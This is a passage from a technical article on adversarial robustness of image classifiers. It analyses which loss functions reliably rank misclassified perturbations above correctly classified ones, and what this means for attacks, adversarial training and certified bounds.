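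Chowdhury and Urner propose giving each training input its own radius, equal to a constant times the distance to the nearest input with a different label. If the constant is at most one half, balls around inputs with different labels cannot overlap. But with a constant of one half and the ℓ∞ norm, every MNIST digit would have a radius of at least 0.37, which is above the 0.3 at which people already saw different digits. Avoiding such changes would require a smaller constant, and the distances in the data set alone do not determine how small.

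A single radius also treats all directions alike, although a large change in brightness may leave an object recognisable and a smaller change in shape may not. In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) replace the ball with a set that depends on both the input and the direction. They call a perturbation safe if it preserves the true label and unsafe if it changes that label, regardless of the network's prediction, so their "safe" does not mean "in S".

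Their measure, Projected Displacement, uses a selection of training images from other classes, 50 per class in their experiments. For each selected image x̃, let u be the direction from x to x̃, scaled to length 1. The threat of δ is

the largest value of max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) / (½ ‖x̃ − x‖) over all selected images x̃

The inner product ⟨δ, u⟩ measures how far δ moves towards x̃. Moving halfway to x̃ gives a value of 1 for that image, while moving at right angles to u or away from x̃ gives 0. A limit of 1 on the threat therefore excludes perturbations that go more than halfway towards any selected image, but allows large changes in other directions. The permitted set is convex and practical to project onto, so projected gradient attacks still work.

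Muthukumar and colleagues tested Projected Displacement on ImageNet with 150 label-preserving corruptions, such as blur, noise and fog at several strengths. It excluded label changes while allowing most of the corruptions, whereas an ℓ∞ radius small enough to exclude label changes also excluded many of the corruptions. However, the label changes in this test replaced one image with another from a different class. These replacements are much easier to detect than the subtle changes in the CIFAR-10 study, so the result does not show that Projected Displacement would exclude those subtle changes.

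Some input-dependent radii are not meant to follow the true classes. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) ranks the training images by the network's confidence and sets each image's radius according to its rank. This does not prevent the ball around an image from crossing a true class boundary.

The monotone loss condition can be applied to other sets of allowed perturbations in place of the ball. Shrinking a ball cannot break the condition because the loss ordering still holds on any subset, but adding perturbations in new directions can break it. If no perturbation in the set changes the true label, the original-label and error-region definitions of an adversarial example are equivalent on that set.

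### The definition used from here on

From here on, a perturbation is "adversarial" if the network gives the perturbed input a label other than the original label of x, whatever the perturbed input shows and whatever the network predicts at x. This definition needs only the network and the data set's labels, and it uses the same label as the loss. The usual robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is also based on it, as in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026). Its drawback is that where a ball crosses a real class boundary, the network classifies some perturbations in A correctly and some in S incorrectly.

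## Which loss functions satisfy the condition

Some losses satisfy the monotone loss condition for every network, input and ball because they have the stronger property described earlier. For a given label, every incorrect output has at least as much loss as every correct one. Any loss without this property violates the condition for some networks.

Ahmadian, Ghatee and Wahlström (2024), in *Superior Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Evaluation of Single-Label Multi-Class Classification Tasks*, call a loss "superior" if every correct output has strictly less loss than every incorrect one. A superior loss therefore satisfies the strict version of the monotone loss condition for every network. They wanted a better way to choose between saved versions of a network during training and did not consider adversarial examples.

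### Two classes

Let the label y be 1 or −1, and let the network predict the sign of a single score f(x). The score is the logit of class 1 minus the logit of class −1, so y·f(x) is the logit margin with its sign reversed. The prediction is correct if y·f(x) is positive and an error otherwise. Many losses have the form φ(y·f(x)), where φ is a function of one number.

Every such loss satisfies the condition if φ is non-increasing:

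1. If a is adversarial, then y·f(x + a) ≤ 0, so its loss is at least φ(0).
2. If s is safe, then y·f(x + s) > 0, so its loss is at most φ(0).
3. Therefore φ(0) is a separating threshold, and the condition holds.

The proof makes no assumptions about the network, the norm or the shape of the ball. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, list four losses of this kind. With m for y·f(x), they are:

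- hinge: max(1 − m, 0)
- sigmoid: 1 − tanh(m)
- exponential: exp(−m)
- logistic: log₂(1 + exp(−m))

All four losses equal 1 at m = 0 and are below 1 for every positive m, so they satisfy the strict version with a threshold of 1. The logistic loss with the natural logarithm is the two-class cross-entropy, and its threshold is log 2.

*Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2020) assumes throughout that φ is non-increasing, and uses this to reach a stronger conclusion, that the largest loss in the ball is the loss at the smallest value of y·f. The monotone loss condition is weaker than this assumption, because a φ that rises and falls among the errors still satisfies it, provided that the loss of an error is never below the loss of any correct output.

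A loss can satisfy the condition and still be hard to maximize. The hinge loss, for example, is zero wherever m is at least 1, so its gradient is zero there. A gradient-based attack that starts from such a confident prediction has no direction to follow.

The squared loss, (1 − m)², fails even with two classes. It falls until m reaches 1 and then rises, so it penalises outputs for being too confidently correct. A correct output with m = 3 has a loss of 4, while an output on the decision boundary, with m = 0, has a loss of 1.

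A one-dimensional example shows how this affects an attack. Let the ball be the interval from −1 to 1, and let m = 1.4 − 1.6δ. The network misclassifies the input when δ ≥ 0.875. At the original input, m is 1.4, which is above the value that minimizes the loss, so gradient ascent increases m by decreasing δ. It moves away from the errors and ends at δ = −1, where the loss is 4. The highest loss among the misclassified perturbations is 1.44, at δ = 1, so even the maximum condition fails.

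### The overlap range of cross-entropy

With K classes, two bounds determine which values cross-entropy, −log p_y, can take:

- In a correct output, p_y is larger than every other probability. The K probabilities add up to 1, so p_y is above 1/K and the loss is below log K.
- In an incorrect output, p_y is at most 1/2, so the loss is at least log 2, as shown earlier.

Between log 2 and log K, the loss does not determine whether the output is correct. Suppose p_y = q for some q between 1/K and 1/2, so the loss is −log q. If the wrong classes share the remaining probability equally, each has less than q and the output is correct. If one wrong class has nearly all of the remaining probability, it has more than q and the output is wrong.

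The overlap range therefore runs from log 2 to log K. It is empty for two classes, so two-class cross-entropy satisfies the condition. The range is 0.69 to 2.30 for 10 classes and 0.69 to 6.91 for 1,000 classes. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (Ahmadian, 2026) proves the same endpoints and shows that they stay the same if ties count as correct or are broken by a fixed order of the classes.

For example, suppose there are three classes and the first is the true one. The output (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) is correct and has a loss of 1.08. The output (0.45, 0.55, 0) is wrong and has a loss of 0.80. Softmax never produces a probability of exactly zero, but replacing the zero with 0.001 barely changes the loss. Ahmadian and colleagues use almost the same pair to motivate their work, but their wrong output gives the true class a probability of 0.49.

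Cross-entropy produces this misordering because it depends only on p_y, while correctness also depends on how the remaining probability is split among the wrong classes. Any other loss that strictly decreases with p_y and ignores the other probabilities, such as 1 − p_y, fails the condition for the same reason.

The number of classes matters less if the network gives most of them almost no probability. Let r be the total probability of all classes except the true one and the strongest wrong one. A correct output then has p_y above (1 − r)/2. If r is at most 0.1 everywhere in the ball, every correct output has p_y above 0.45 and a loss below 0.80. Only losses between 0.69 and 0.80 are ambiguous, whether there are 10 classes or 1,000. The condition is most likely to fail where the network spreads its probability over several wrong classes.

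Cross-entropy is monotone in each logit separately. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) uses this property to bound the largest loss in a ball by taking the worst value of each logit difference separately. But the property does not prevent the misordering above. Relative to the true logit, the second logit is higher in the wrong output than in the correct one, but the third is lower. The loss falls because the change in the third logit has the larger effect.

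### Squared error on probabilities

With two classes, squared error on probabilities equals 2(1 − p_y)², which decreases as p_y increases, so it satisfies the condition. Squared loss on a score behaves differently because a score can overshoot its target, whereas a probability cannot exceed 1.

Squared error does not satisfy the condition when there are three or more classes. For the pair above, the correct output has a squared error of 0.66² + 0.33² + 0.33² = 0.653, while the wrong output has a lower squared error of 0.55² + 0.55² = 0.605.

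The overlap range again follows from two bounds. The squared error equals 1 − 2p_y plus the sum of the squared probabilities. In a correct output no probability exceeds p_y, so that sum is at most p_y and the squared error is at most 1 − p_y, which is below (K − 1)/K because p_y is above 1/K. A wrong output has a squared error of at least 1/2, as shown earlier. The overlap range is therefore 1/2 to (K − 1)/K, which is 0.5 to 0.67 for three classes and 0.5 to 0.9 for ten. It stays below 1 for any number of classes, whereas the overlap range of cross-entropy grows without limit.

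Ahmadian and colleagues make both losses satisfy the condition by adding a constant penalty to every wrong output. Their penalty is the upper limit on the loss of a correct output, which is log K for cross-entropy and (K − 1)/K for squared error. Ahmadian shows that the penalty only has to be as large as the width of the range where the losses of correct and wrong outputs overlap. For cross-entropy with ten classes, this reduces the penalty from log 10 = 2.30 to log 10 − log 2 = 1.61.

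The repair does little to help a gradient attack. The penalty is constant over misclassified perturbations and zero over safe ones, so the gradient is unchanged except on the decision boundary, where the loss now jumps, and the search follows the same path as before. The only benefit is that an attack that keeps the highest-loss perturbation it has visited will no longer discard a misclassified perturbation in favour of a safe one. Checking the prediction at every step would do the same.

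### The example of Robey and colleagues

Robey and colleagues use a general version of this misordering to argue that attacks should not maximise cross-entropy. Their Example 1 compares two outputs, with the first class as the true one. They write ε for a small positive number that has nothing to do with the radius of the ball, so h replaces it here:

z_A = (1/K + h, 1/K − h, 1/K, …, 1/K)

z_B = (0.5 − h, 0.5 + h, 0, …, 0)

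They call these logit vectors but treat the entries as probabilities. They conclude that an adversary who maximises cross-entropy "will always choose" z_A, the correct output, over z_B, the wrong one.

This holds only for some values of K and h. The correct output has more loss exactly when 1/K + h < 0.5 − h, which means

h < 1/4 − 1/(2K)

For K = 2, the right-hand side is zero, so no positive h satisfies the inequality and the wrong output always has more loss. For K = 3, h must be below 1/12, or about 0.083. For K ≥ 7, the inequality holds for every allowed h, because h can be at most 1/K if the probabilities are to stay non-negative. With ten classes and h = 0.01, the losses are 2.21 for z_A and 0.71 for z_B.

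Both outputs here are invented, but the three-class linear classifier mentioned earlier has a misordered pair inside an actual ball. It takes two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and outputs the logits −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. The original input is (0, −1), the first class is the true one, and the ball has an ℓ2 radius of 0.8.

| Perturbation | Logits | Cross-entropy | Logit margin | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
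| (0, 0.8) | 0.20, 0, 0 | 0.970 | −0.20 | correct |
| (0.57, 0.57) | 0.43, −0.57, 0.57 | 0.920 | 0.13 | wrong |

The first perturbation has the highest cross-entropy in the ball. It brings the scores of both wrong classes fairly close to the true class's score, while the second perturbation brings one wrong class's score above the true class's and pushes the other far below. So the misordering does not require a curved decision boundary or an unusual network.

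With K classes, the cross-entropy loss of a safe perturbation is below log K, which is 2.30 for ten classes. Dividing by log 2 to make cross-entropy an upper bound on the 0-1 loss raises the limit to 3.32 for ten classes and 9.97 for 1,000. Robey and colleagues also remark that the largest surrogate loss in a ball can be "arbitrarily large" while the attack that finds it causes no error. This is false for cross-entropy when K is fixed, and the loss of z_A tends to infinity only because K does.

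The remark is true of upper bounds in general. The squared loss (1 − m)² is at least 1 for every error, so it is an upper bound on the 0-1 loss, and it grows without limit as a correct prediction becomes more confident.

### Losses based on the margin

Cross-entropy adds up the contributions of all the wrong classes, so a safe perturbation with several moderately strong wrong classes can have a higher loss than a misclassified one with a single wrong class scoring above the true class. The logit margin avoids this by using only the strongest wrong class. Its sign separates safe from adversarial perturbations, so zero is a separating threshold for every network and the strict version of the condition holds.

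Any non-decreasing function of the logit margin also satisfies the condition. One example is the multi-class hinge loss, max(0, 1 + logit margin), which is below 1 for correct outputs and at least 1 for errors. The version of the hinge loss that sums max(0, 1 + z_j − z_y) over all wrong classes j does not satisfy the condition. If the first class is the true one, the correct logits (1, 0.9, 0.9) have a loss of 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, which is more than the loss of 1.1 for the wrong logits (0, 0.1, −2).

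The margin of a single wrong class, z_j − z_y, also fails the condition. Suppose an attack on a picture of a cat tries to raise the logit of ship above that of cat. If the logits for cat, dog and ship are 0, 1 and −5, the network is wrong, but the margin of ship is −5. This is lower than the margin of −0.5 for logits of 1, 0 and 0.5, where the network is right. To satisfy the condition, the attack has to try every wrong class and keep the largest margin, which is the logit margin. Robey and colleagues do this in their attack.

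They also propose a smooth replacement for the largest margin, in which a positive constant μ controls the smoothing:

smoothed margin = (1/μ) · log(the sum of exp(μ(z_j − z_y)) over all wrong classes j)

The smoothed margin is an upper bound on the logit margin, although the paper describes it as a lower bound, which would preserve the guarantee that a positive value means an error. If two wrong classes tie with the true one, the logit margin is 0 but the smoothed margin is (log 2)/μ. Breaking the tie slightly in favour of the true class makes the output correct but leaves the smoothed margin positive, so the smoothed margin does not satisfy the condition.

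The smoothed margin shows which safe perturbations cross-entropy can rank above adversarial ones. It exceeds the logit margin by at most log(K − 1)/μ. With μ = 1, it orders outputs exactly as cross-entropy does, because cross-entropy is log(1 + exp(smoothed margin)). Every adversarial perturbation has a smoothed margin of at least zero, so a safe perturbation can have more cross-entropy than an adversarial one only if its logit margin is above −log(K − 1), which is −2.20 for ten classes and −6.91 for 1,000.

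Multiplying every logit by μ before computing cross-entropy narrows this zone to margins above −log(K − 1)/μ, but it also pushes the probabilities closer to 0 and 1, where the gradient of cross-entropy vanishes. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, examined a CIFAR-10 network with logits so large that almost every entry of the gradient was rounded to zero. Dividing the logits by a constant restored the gradient without changing any prediction.

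### Normalised margins

The logit margin also changes when all the logits are multiplied by a constant. To remove this dependence, Croce and Hein divide it by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, z_(1) and z_(3):

difference-of-logits ratio = (largest z_j among the wrong classes j − z_y) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

The ratio needs at least three classes. Its denominator is positive unless three classes tie for first place, in which case the ratio is undefined. Wherever it is defined, the ratio therefore has the same sign as the logit margin and satisfies the condition with a threshold of zero. It lies between −1 and 0 for correct outputs and is zero or more for errors.

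Croce and Hein also use a targeted version, which replaces the strongest wrong class with a chosen one and changes the denominator. Like the margin of a single class, it fails the condition when used with only one target, because the network may predict a different wrong class. They run it for nine target classes in turn, which covers every possible error on CIFAR-10.

Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, define the margin with probabilities instead of logits:

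probability margin = (largest p_j among the wrong classes j) − p_y

Softmax preserves order, so the probability margin has the same sign as the logit margin and also satisfies the condition with a threshold of zero. It lies between −1 and 1. Unlike the logit margin's gradient, its gradient approaches zero as p_y approaches 1.

Neither of the probability margin's two terms, p_y and the largest wrong probability, satisfies the condition alone. Minimising p_y is equivalent to maximising cross-entropy, which fails the condition. The largest wrong probability fails because, when the first class is the true one, it is 0.49 for the correctly classified output (0.51, 0.49, 0) but only 0.36 for the misclassified output (0.30, 0.36, 0.34). The attack of Xie and colleagues first uses the terms separately to explore different directions, then uses the full probability margin in its second stage.

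The table compares these losses on the cat picture from the first section. The first perturbation gives dog the highest score, and the second raises only the score for ship, which stays in third place.

| Input | Cross-entropy | Logit margin | Probability margin | Difference-of-logits ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.408 | −1 | −0.420 | −0.500 |
| First perturbation | 0.975 | 0.3 | 0.132 | 0.200 |
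| Second perturbation | 0.531 | −1 | −0.372 | −0.909 |

The second perturbation leaves the logit margin the same as for the original, raises the probability margin and lowers the ratio. All three losses are consistent with the condition, which does not rank safe perturbations against each other. An attack can therefore take different paths, and succeed at different rates, under two losses that both satisfy the condition.

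### Divergence from the clean prediction

Some methods compare the output at the perturbed input with the output at the original input instead of with the label. The best known is TRADES, a training method by Zhang, Yu and colleagues. It minimises the ordinary loss on the original input plus the largest difference between the original output and any output in the ball.

For two classes, their theory uses the term φ(f(x)·f(x + δ)/λ), where φ is one of the four losses listed earlier and λ is a positive constant. If the network classifies x correctly, f(x) has the same sign as y, so the term is a non-increasing function of y·f(x + δ) and satisfies the condition. If the network misclassifies x, f(x) has the opposite sign, so the perturbations that correct the mistake have the most loss, and the condition fails if the ball contains any. The original-label and prediction-change definitions conflict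 here again.

For more than two classes, Zhang, Yu and colleagues replace φ with a loss such as the cross-entropy between the two outputs. This is the sum of −p_k · log q_k over all classes k, where p and q are the output probabilities for the original and perturbed inputs. Subtracting its value at q = p gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far q is from p. That value does not depend on the perturbation, so subtracting it does not change the order of perturbations by loss.

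This divergence can violate the condition even with only two classes and a correct original prediction. Suppose the network gives a picture of a cat probabilities of 0.55 for cat and 0.45 for dog. One perturbation changes them to 0.48 and 0.52, which is an error with a divergence of 0.010. Another changes them to 0.95 and 0.05, which is correct with a divergence of 0.688. The safe perturbation has the larger divergence because the divergence measures the size of the change, not whether it favours the right class.

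How easily this happens depends on the original confidence. If the model originally gives cat a probability of 0.55, a perturbation that raises it to 0.60 has more divergence than one that produces a tie. When the original probability is 0.99, a safe perturbation has more divergence than a tie only if it puts the logit for cat about 69 above the logit for dog.

A search for the largest divergence also has no useful gradient at the original input, where the divergence is at its minimum of zero. Zhang, Yu and colleagues therefore start from a slightly perturbed copy. From there, increasing the divergence can lead either towards the decision boundary or towards greater confidence in the right answer.

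This problem is more serious for an attack that searches for errors than for TRADES, which trains the model to keep its output stable throughout the ball. The theory behind TRADES requires a calibrated loss, meaning roughly that minimising its average also minimises the error rate. Cross-entropy is calibrated but can violate the monotone loss condition, so calibration does not imply the condition.

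### Verdicts for common losses

In the table, "satisfies" means that the condition holds for every network and ball on which the loss is defined. "Fails" means that some network and ball violate it.

| Loss | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, hinge, sigmoid and exponential (two classes) | satisfies | non-increasing in y·f, so φ(0) is a threshold |
| Squared loss on the score (two classes) | fails | rises again once y·f exceeds 1 |
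| Cross-entropy, two classes | satisfies | threshold of log 2 |
| Cross-entropy, three or more classes | fails | overlap range from log 2 to log K |
| Squared error on probabilities, two classes | satisfies | threshold of 1/2 |
| Squared error on probabilities, three or more classes | fails | overlap range from 1/2 to (K − 1)/K |
| Logit margin | satisfies | zero or more exactly for errors |
| Multi-class hinge, strongest wrong class | satisfies | non-decreasing in the logit margin, threshold of 1 |
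| Multi-class hinge, summed over three or more classes | fails | several close wrong classes can outweigh one error |
| Margin of one chosen wrong class, three or more classes | fails | misses errors in favour of other classes |
| Probability margin | satisfies | same sign as the logit margin |
| Difference-of-logits ratio | satisfies | same sign as the logit margin |
| Divergence from the clean prediction | fails | also increases when the network becomes more confident in the true class |

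## Using the largest loss to find or rule out misclassification

If a search for high loss finds a perturbation that the network misclassifies, checking the prediction confirms the error, whatever the loss. If the network correctly classifies even the highest-loss perturbation in the ball, a tester may want to conclude that the ball contains no errors, but this conclusion depends on how loss relates to misclassification.

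### From a correct maximiser to an empty adversarial set

The inference has three premises:

1. The perturbation m has the largest loss in the ball.
2. If the ball contains an adversarial perturbation, every perturbation with the largest loss is adversarial.
3. The network classifies x + m correctly.

If A were not empty, the first two premises would make m adversarial, which contradicts the third. A is therefore empty.

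The premise linking loss to error is a strict form of the maximum condition. Under the ordinary form, a safe perturbation can tie for the largest loss, as with the capped cross-entropy in the square. With only the ordinary form, a tester must also show that m is the only maximiser or check the prediction at every maximiser.

The strict version of the monotone loss condition implies this premise but is stronger than the inference requires, because every maximiser can be adversarial even when some other adversarial perturbation has no more loss than a safe one.

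The remaining difficulty is that m must be a global maximum. Suppose the ball is the interval from −1 to 1 and the logit margin has two peaks, one of −0.2 at δ = −0.6 and one of 0.3 at δ = 0.7. The logit margin satisfies the strict monotone loss condition for every network, but a gradient search that starts near the left peak stops there. The prediction at that peak is correct, so the search misses the errors on the right. To rule out missed errors, the tester needs an upper bound on the largest loss in the ball, but a search gives only a lower bound, however many restarts it uses.

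### Two-class linear classifiers

For a linear classifier with two classes, a formula replaces the search for the largest loss. Let the label y be 1 or −1, the score be w·x, and the loss be φ(y(w·x)), where φ is non-increasing. The dual norm of w, written ‖w‖∗, is the largest value of w·u over all u with ‖u‖ ≤ 1. The dual of the ℓ∞ norm is the ℓ1 norm, which sums the absolute values of the weights, and the ℓ2 norm is its own dual.

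1. A perturbation δ changes y(w·x) by y(w·δ).
2. By the definition of the dual norm, the lowest value of y(w·δ) in the ball is −ε‖w‖∗.
3. Since φ is non-increasing, the loss is largest where y(w·(x + δ)) is smallest.

The largest loss in the ball is therefore

φ(y(w·x) − ε‖w‖∗)

The ℓ2 perturbation with the largest loss is −εy·w/‖w‖₂, which points straight at the decision boundary when the prediction is correct. *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Charles, Wright and colleagues, 2019) proves this case, and *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* gives the formula for ℓ∞.

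For example, let w = (2, −1), x = (1, 0.5) and y = 1, so y(w·x) is 1.5. The loss is logistic, with the natural logarithm, so its separating threshold is log 2, about 0.693.

| Norm | ε | ‖w‖∗ | Smallest y(w·(x + δ)) | Largest loss | Prediction there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.4 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.554 | correct |
| ℓ∞ | 0.6 | 3 | −0.3 | 0.854 | wrong |
| ℓ2 | 0.6 | 2.236 | 0.158 | 0.617 | correct |

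The maximiser argument works in all three cases because the formula guarantees a global maximum and the logistic loss satisfies the strict ordering for two classes. The first error appears at a radius of y(w·x)/‖w‖∗, where the smallest score reaches zero. This radius is 0.5 for ℓ∞ and 0.671 for ℓ2. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as a normalised margin.

The formula also makes adversarial training easier to analyse. Charles and colleagues study the logistic loss on data that some linear classifier separates with every example at least γ from the boundary. If the perturbation radius α is below γ, gradient descent on the perturbed examples finds a classifier whose boundary is at least α from every example in a number of steps polynomial in 1/(γ − α), while ordinary gradient descent can need exponentially many. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) still uses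 the linear setting, with logistic loss and ℓ∞ perturbations.

In a deep network, the formula applies only to the last layer. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) applies it to a ball around that layer's input instead of a ball around the image. The result is exact for the ball it uses, but not for a ball of images, because the earlier layers turn that ball into some other shape.

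### A linear classifier with three classes

The argument can fail with a third class, even though the classifier is linear and the maximum is exact. In the three-class example from the previous section, which Robey and colleagues constructed, the input is x = (0, −1) and the perturbations lie in an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.8. The classifier's logits are a matrix times the perturbed input.

| Class | Row of the matrix | Logit at x + δ |
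|---|---|---|
| 1 (true) | (0, −1) | 1 − δ₂ |
| 2 | (−1, 0) | −δ₁ |
| 3 | (1, 0) | δ₁ |

The cross-entropy is therefore

log(1 + (exp(δ₁) + exp(−δ₁)) · exp(δ₂ − 1))

Robey and colleagues locate its maximum by inspecting a plot, but a short calculation also works:

1. Raising δ₂ always raises the loss, so the maximiser lies on the upper edge of the ball, where δ₂ = √(0.64 − δ₁²).
2. Along that edge, the logarithm of the product inside the brackets changes with δ₁ at the rate tanh(δ₁) − δ₁/√(0.64 − δ₁²). For positive δ₁, tanh(δ₁) is below δ₁ and the fraction is at least δ₁/0.8, so the rate is negative.
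3. The loss is the same for δ₁ and −δ₁, so it falls in both directions from δ₁ = 0. The only maximiser is (0, 0.8).

This is the safe perturbation from the previous section, with a cross-entropy of 0.970. The logit margin is the larger of δ₂ − 1 − δ₁ and δ₂ − 1 + δ₁. Its highest value in the ball is 0.8·√2 − 1 = 0.131, at (−0.566, 0.566) and (0.566, 0.566). The network misclassifies both of these perturbations, but their cross-entropy is only 0.920.

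A better search for the largest loss would not help, because gradient ascent on cross-entropy from the original input already reaches the true maximum. It moves straight up the line δ₁ = 0 and passes through only safe perturbations on the way. The maximum condition is the premise that fails.

The failure does not depend on the exact radius. The calculation above works for any radius ε up to 1. The loss is largest at (0, ε), where it equals log(1 + 2·exp(ε − 1)). The ball starts to include misclassified points when ε·√2 reaches 1, at a radius of about 0.707.

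| Radius | Largest cross-entropy | Prediction at the maximiser | Errors in the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.641 | correct | none |
| 0.6 | 0.850 | correct | none |
| 0.8 | 0.970 | correct | some |
| 1.0 | 1.099 | tie, counted as an error | some |

At every radius from 0.707 up to but not including 1, the maximiser argument wrongly concludes that the ball contains no errors.

### Maximising the margin instead

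In Robey and colleagues' Proposition 1, the attacker avoids this failure by maximising z_j − z_y over every wrong class j and every perturbation in the ball. If the largest difference is positive, the perturbation that attains it causes an error. If it is negative, no perturbation in the ball causes an error, because an error in favour of class j requires z_j to be at least z_y.

The proposition holds for every network because the logit margin always satisfies the strict maximum condition. The only case that needs care is when the largest margin is exactly zero. Robey and colleagues count this case as robust, although their proof covers only positive and negative values. If a tie counts as an error, as it does here, a largest margin of zero means that the ball contains an error.

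They present this as an extension of *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019), pointing out that its theorem covers only linear functions. That paper's MultiTargeted attack also maximises z_j − z_y for each wrong class separately, dividing a fixed number of restarts among the classes. Splitting the search can also help the attack avoid poor local maxima. In one of the paper's two-dimensional illustrations, MultiTargeted succeeds every time, while ordinary projected gradient ascent with two restarts succeeds 75 per cent of the time.

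The proposition removes the doubt about the loss, but a search can still miss the point where the loss is largest. Robey and colleagues write that the attacker can now maximise the classification error directly with gradient methods. The two problems do have the same solutions, but in a deep network z_j − z_y can have many local maxima, like the two-peaked margin above.

### What a low worst-case loss proves

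A defender can get a guarantee from cross-entropy without any ordering. Cross-entropy divided by log 2 is at least as large as the 0-1 loss at every perturbation, so its largest value in the ball is at least as large as the largest 0-1 loss. The latter is 1 if A contains anything and 0 if A is empty. Averaging over a test set gives

robust error ≤ average of the largest cross-entropy in each ball / log 2

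where the robust error is the share of inputs whose ball contains an adversarial perturbation. If the average on the right is 0.1 before the division, the robust error is at most 14.4 per cent. The argument compares each perturbation's loss with its own 0-1 loss, never with the loss of another perturbation.

For a single input, a largest cross-entropy below log 2 therefore rules out errors, but one above log 2 doesn't show whether there are any. In the three-class example, the largest loss is 0.850 at radius 0.6, where there are no errors, and 0.970 at radius 0.8, where there are some. The log 2 threshold proves robustness only up to a radius of 1 − log 2, about 0.307, although the classifier is robust up to 0.707.

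Training cannot always make the worst-case loss low. *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (2021) computes the smallest average worst-case loss that any classifier can achieve on a given two-class distribution. Suppose the data consist of one cat and one dog, equally likely, whose balls share a point. A classifier can lower the loss for one label at that point only by raising it for the other, so the average of the two largest losses cannot fall below log 2. The bound on robust error is then at least 100 per cent, although a classifier that always predicts cat has a robust error of only 50 per cent.

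The theory behind TRADES also uses an upper bound. Zhang, Yu and colleagues bound the gap between robust error and the lowest possible ordinary error for a loss φ with φ(0) ≥ 1. When φ is non-increasing, every perturbation that changes the sign of the score has a loss of at least 1, and the proof does not require ranking perturbations by loss.

This weakens Robey and colleagues' conclusion that replacing the 0-1 loss with a surrogate "voids all guarantees" on robustness. They support it with an inequality that bounds the 0-1 loss at the perturbation that maximises cross-entropy. But the same upper bound holds for the largest 0-1 loss in the ball, so a defender who actually minimises the largest cross-entropy does obtain a guarantee. Their objection to the attacker's use of a surrogate still holds, because a high upper bound on the 0-1 loss does not guarantee a misclassification.

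In practice, the defender usually loses the guarantee because adversarial training measures the loss only at the perturbations its search finds. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that the training therefore minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss. The robust error can still be large when this lower bound is small.

### Separate objectives for the attacker and the defender

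Robey and colleagues combine the two arguments. In the min-max problem, the attacker and the defender compete over a single quantity, so their game is zero-sum. In the new formulation, each optimises a quantity suited to its task:

minimise over θ the average of L(θ, x + d, y), where d maximises the logit margin over the ball

Here L is a surrogate loss that bounds the 0-1 loss from above. The attacker maximizes the margin because a maximum of zero or more identifies an error. The defender minimizes the surrogate loss because lowering it lowers a bound on the robust error. The game is no longer zero-sum, because the attacker's best perturbation need not have the largest surrogate loss.

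With cross-entropy divided by log 2 as the surrogate, the defender's bound is also at least as tight as before, because the loss at d cannot exceed the largest loss in the ball. The loss at d is enough to bound the robust error because the network misclassifies x + d whenever the ball contains any error. In the three-class example at radius 0.35, the bound is 0.98 with the loss at d and 1.03 with the largest loss. Only the first rules out an error, because it is below 1.

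Each training step then works as follows:

1. For every wrong class j, search the ball for the largest z_j − z_y.
2. Keep the perturbation with the largest value overall.
3. Update the weights to lower the cross-entropy at that perturbation.

A network with ten classes needs nine searches per image, and one with 1,000 classes needs 999. A smoothed variant uses all of these perturbations in the update and gives more weight to those with larger margins. The first two steps also form an attack called BETA, which comes close to AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. But the training guarantee requires the search to find the true maximiser. If it returns a safe perturbation from a ball that contains errors, that perturbation's loss can be too low to bound the robust error.

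### Certificates that bound the loss from above

A certificate replaces the search with a bound that covers every perturbation in the ball. Computing an exact answer is impractical for large networks. Brau and colleagues note that deciding robustness exactly is NP-complete for networks with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. In *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*, Wong and Kolter instead enlarge the set of possible outputs to one that is easy to handle.

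Wong and Kolter first calculate a range for the input to each ReLU. If the range includes both positive and negative numbers, they replace the ReLU's graph over that range with the triangle that encloses it. The resulting set of logit vectors is convex and contains every vector that inputs in the ball can produce, along with some that no input in the ball produces. Minimising z_y − z_j over this set is a linear program, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. Wong and Kolter do not need to solve it exactly, because any feasible solution of its dual problem gives a lower bound on the minimum. A single backward pass through a slightly modified network produces such a solution.

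Let J_j be this lower limit on z_y − z_j. Their Theorem 2 states that the largest loss in the ball is at most the loss of an artificial logit vector, with 0 for the true class and −J_j for each wrong class j. The proof has three steps:

1. Subtract z_y from every logit. The theorem assumes that this leaves the loss unchanged, as it does for cross-entropy. The true logit is now 0 and each wrong logit is z_j − z_y.
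2. Replace each wrong logit with its largest value over the enlarged set. The loss cannot fall, because it is monotone.
3. Replace each largest value with −J_j, which is at least as large. Again the loss cannot fall.

"Monotone" here means that the loss never falls when a wrong logit rises and the others stay fixed. Cross-entropy has this property even where it violates the monotone loss condition, as the previous section showed. The proof does not need that condition because it only compares a logit vector with one in which every wrong logit is at least as high.

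For the three-class example at radius 0.8, each wrong logit has a maximum of 0.131 after the subtraction, so the theorem bounds the cross-entropy by 1.188. The true maximum is 0.970. The bound is loose because the class 2 logit is largest on the left of the ball and the class 3 logit on the right, while the artificial vector combines the two maxima.

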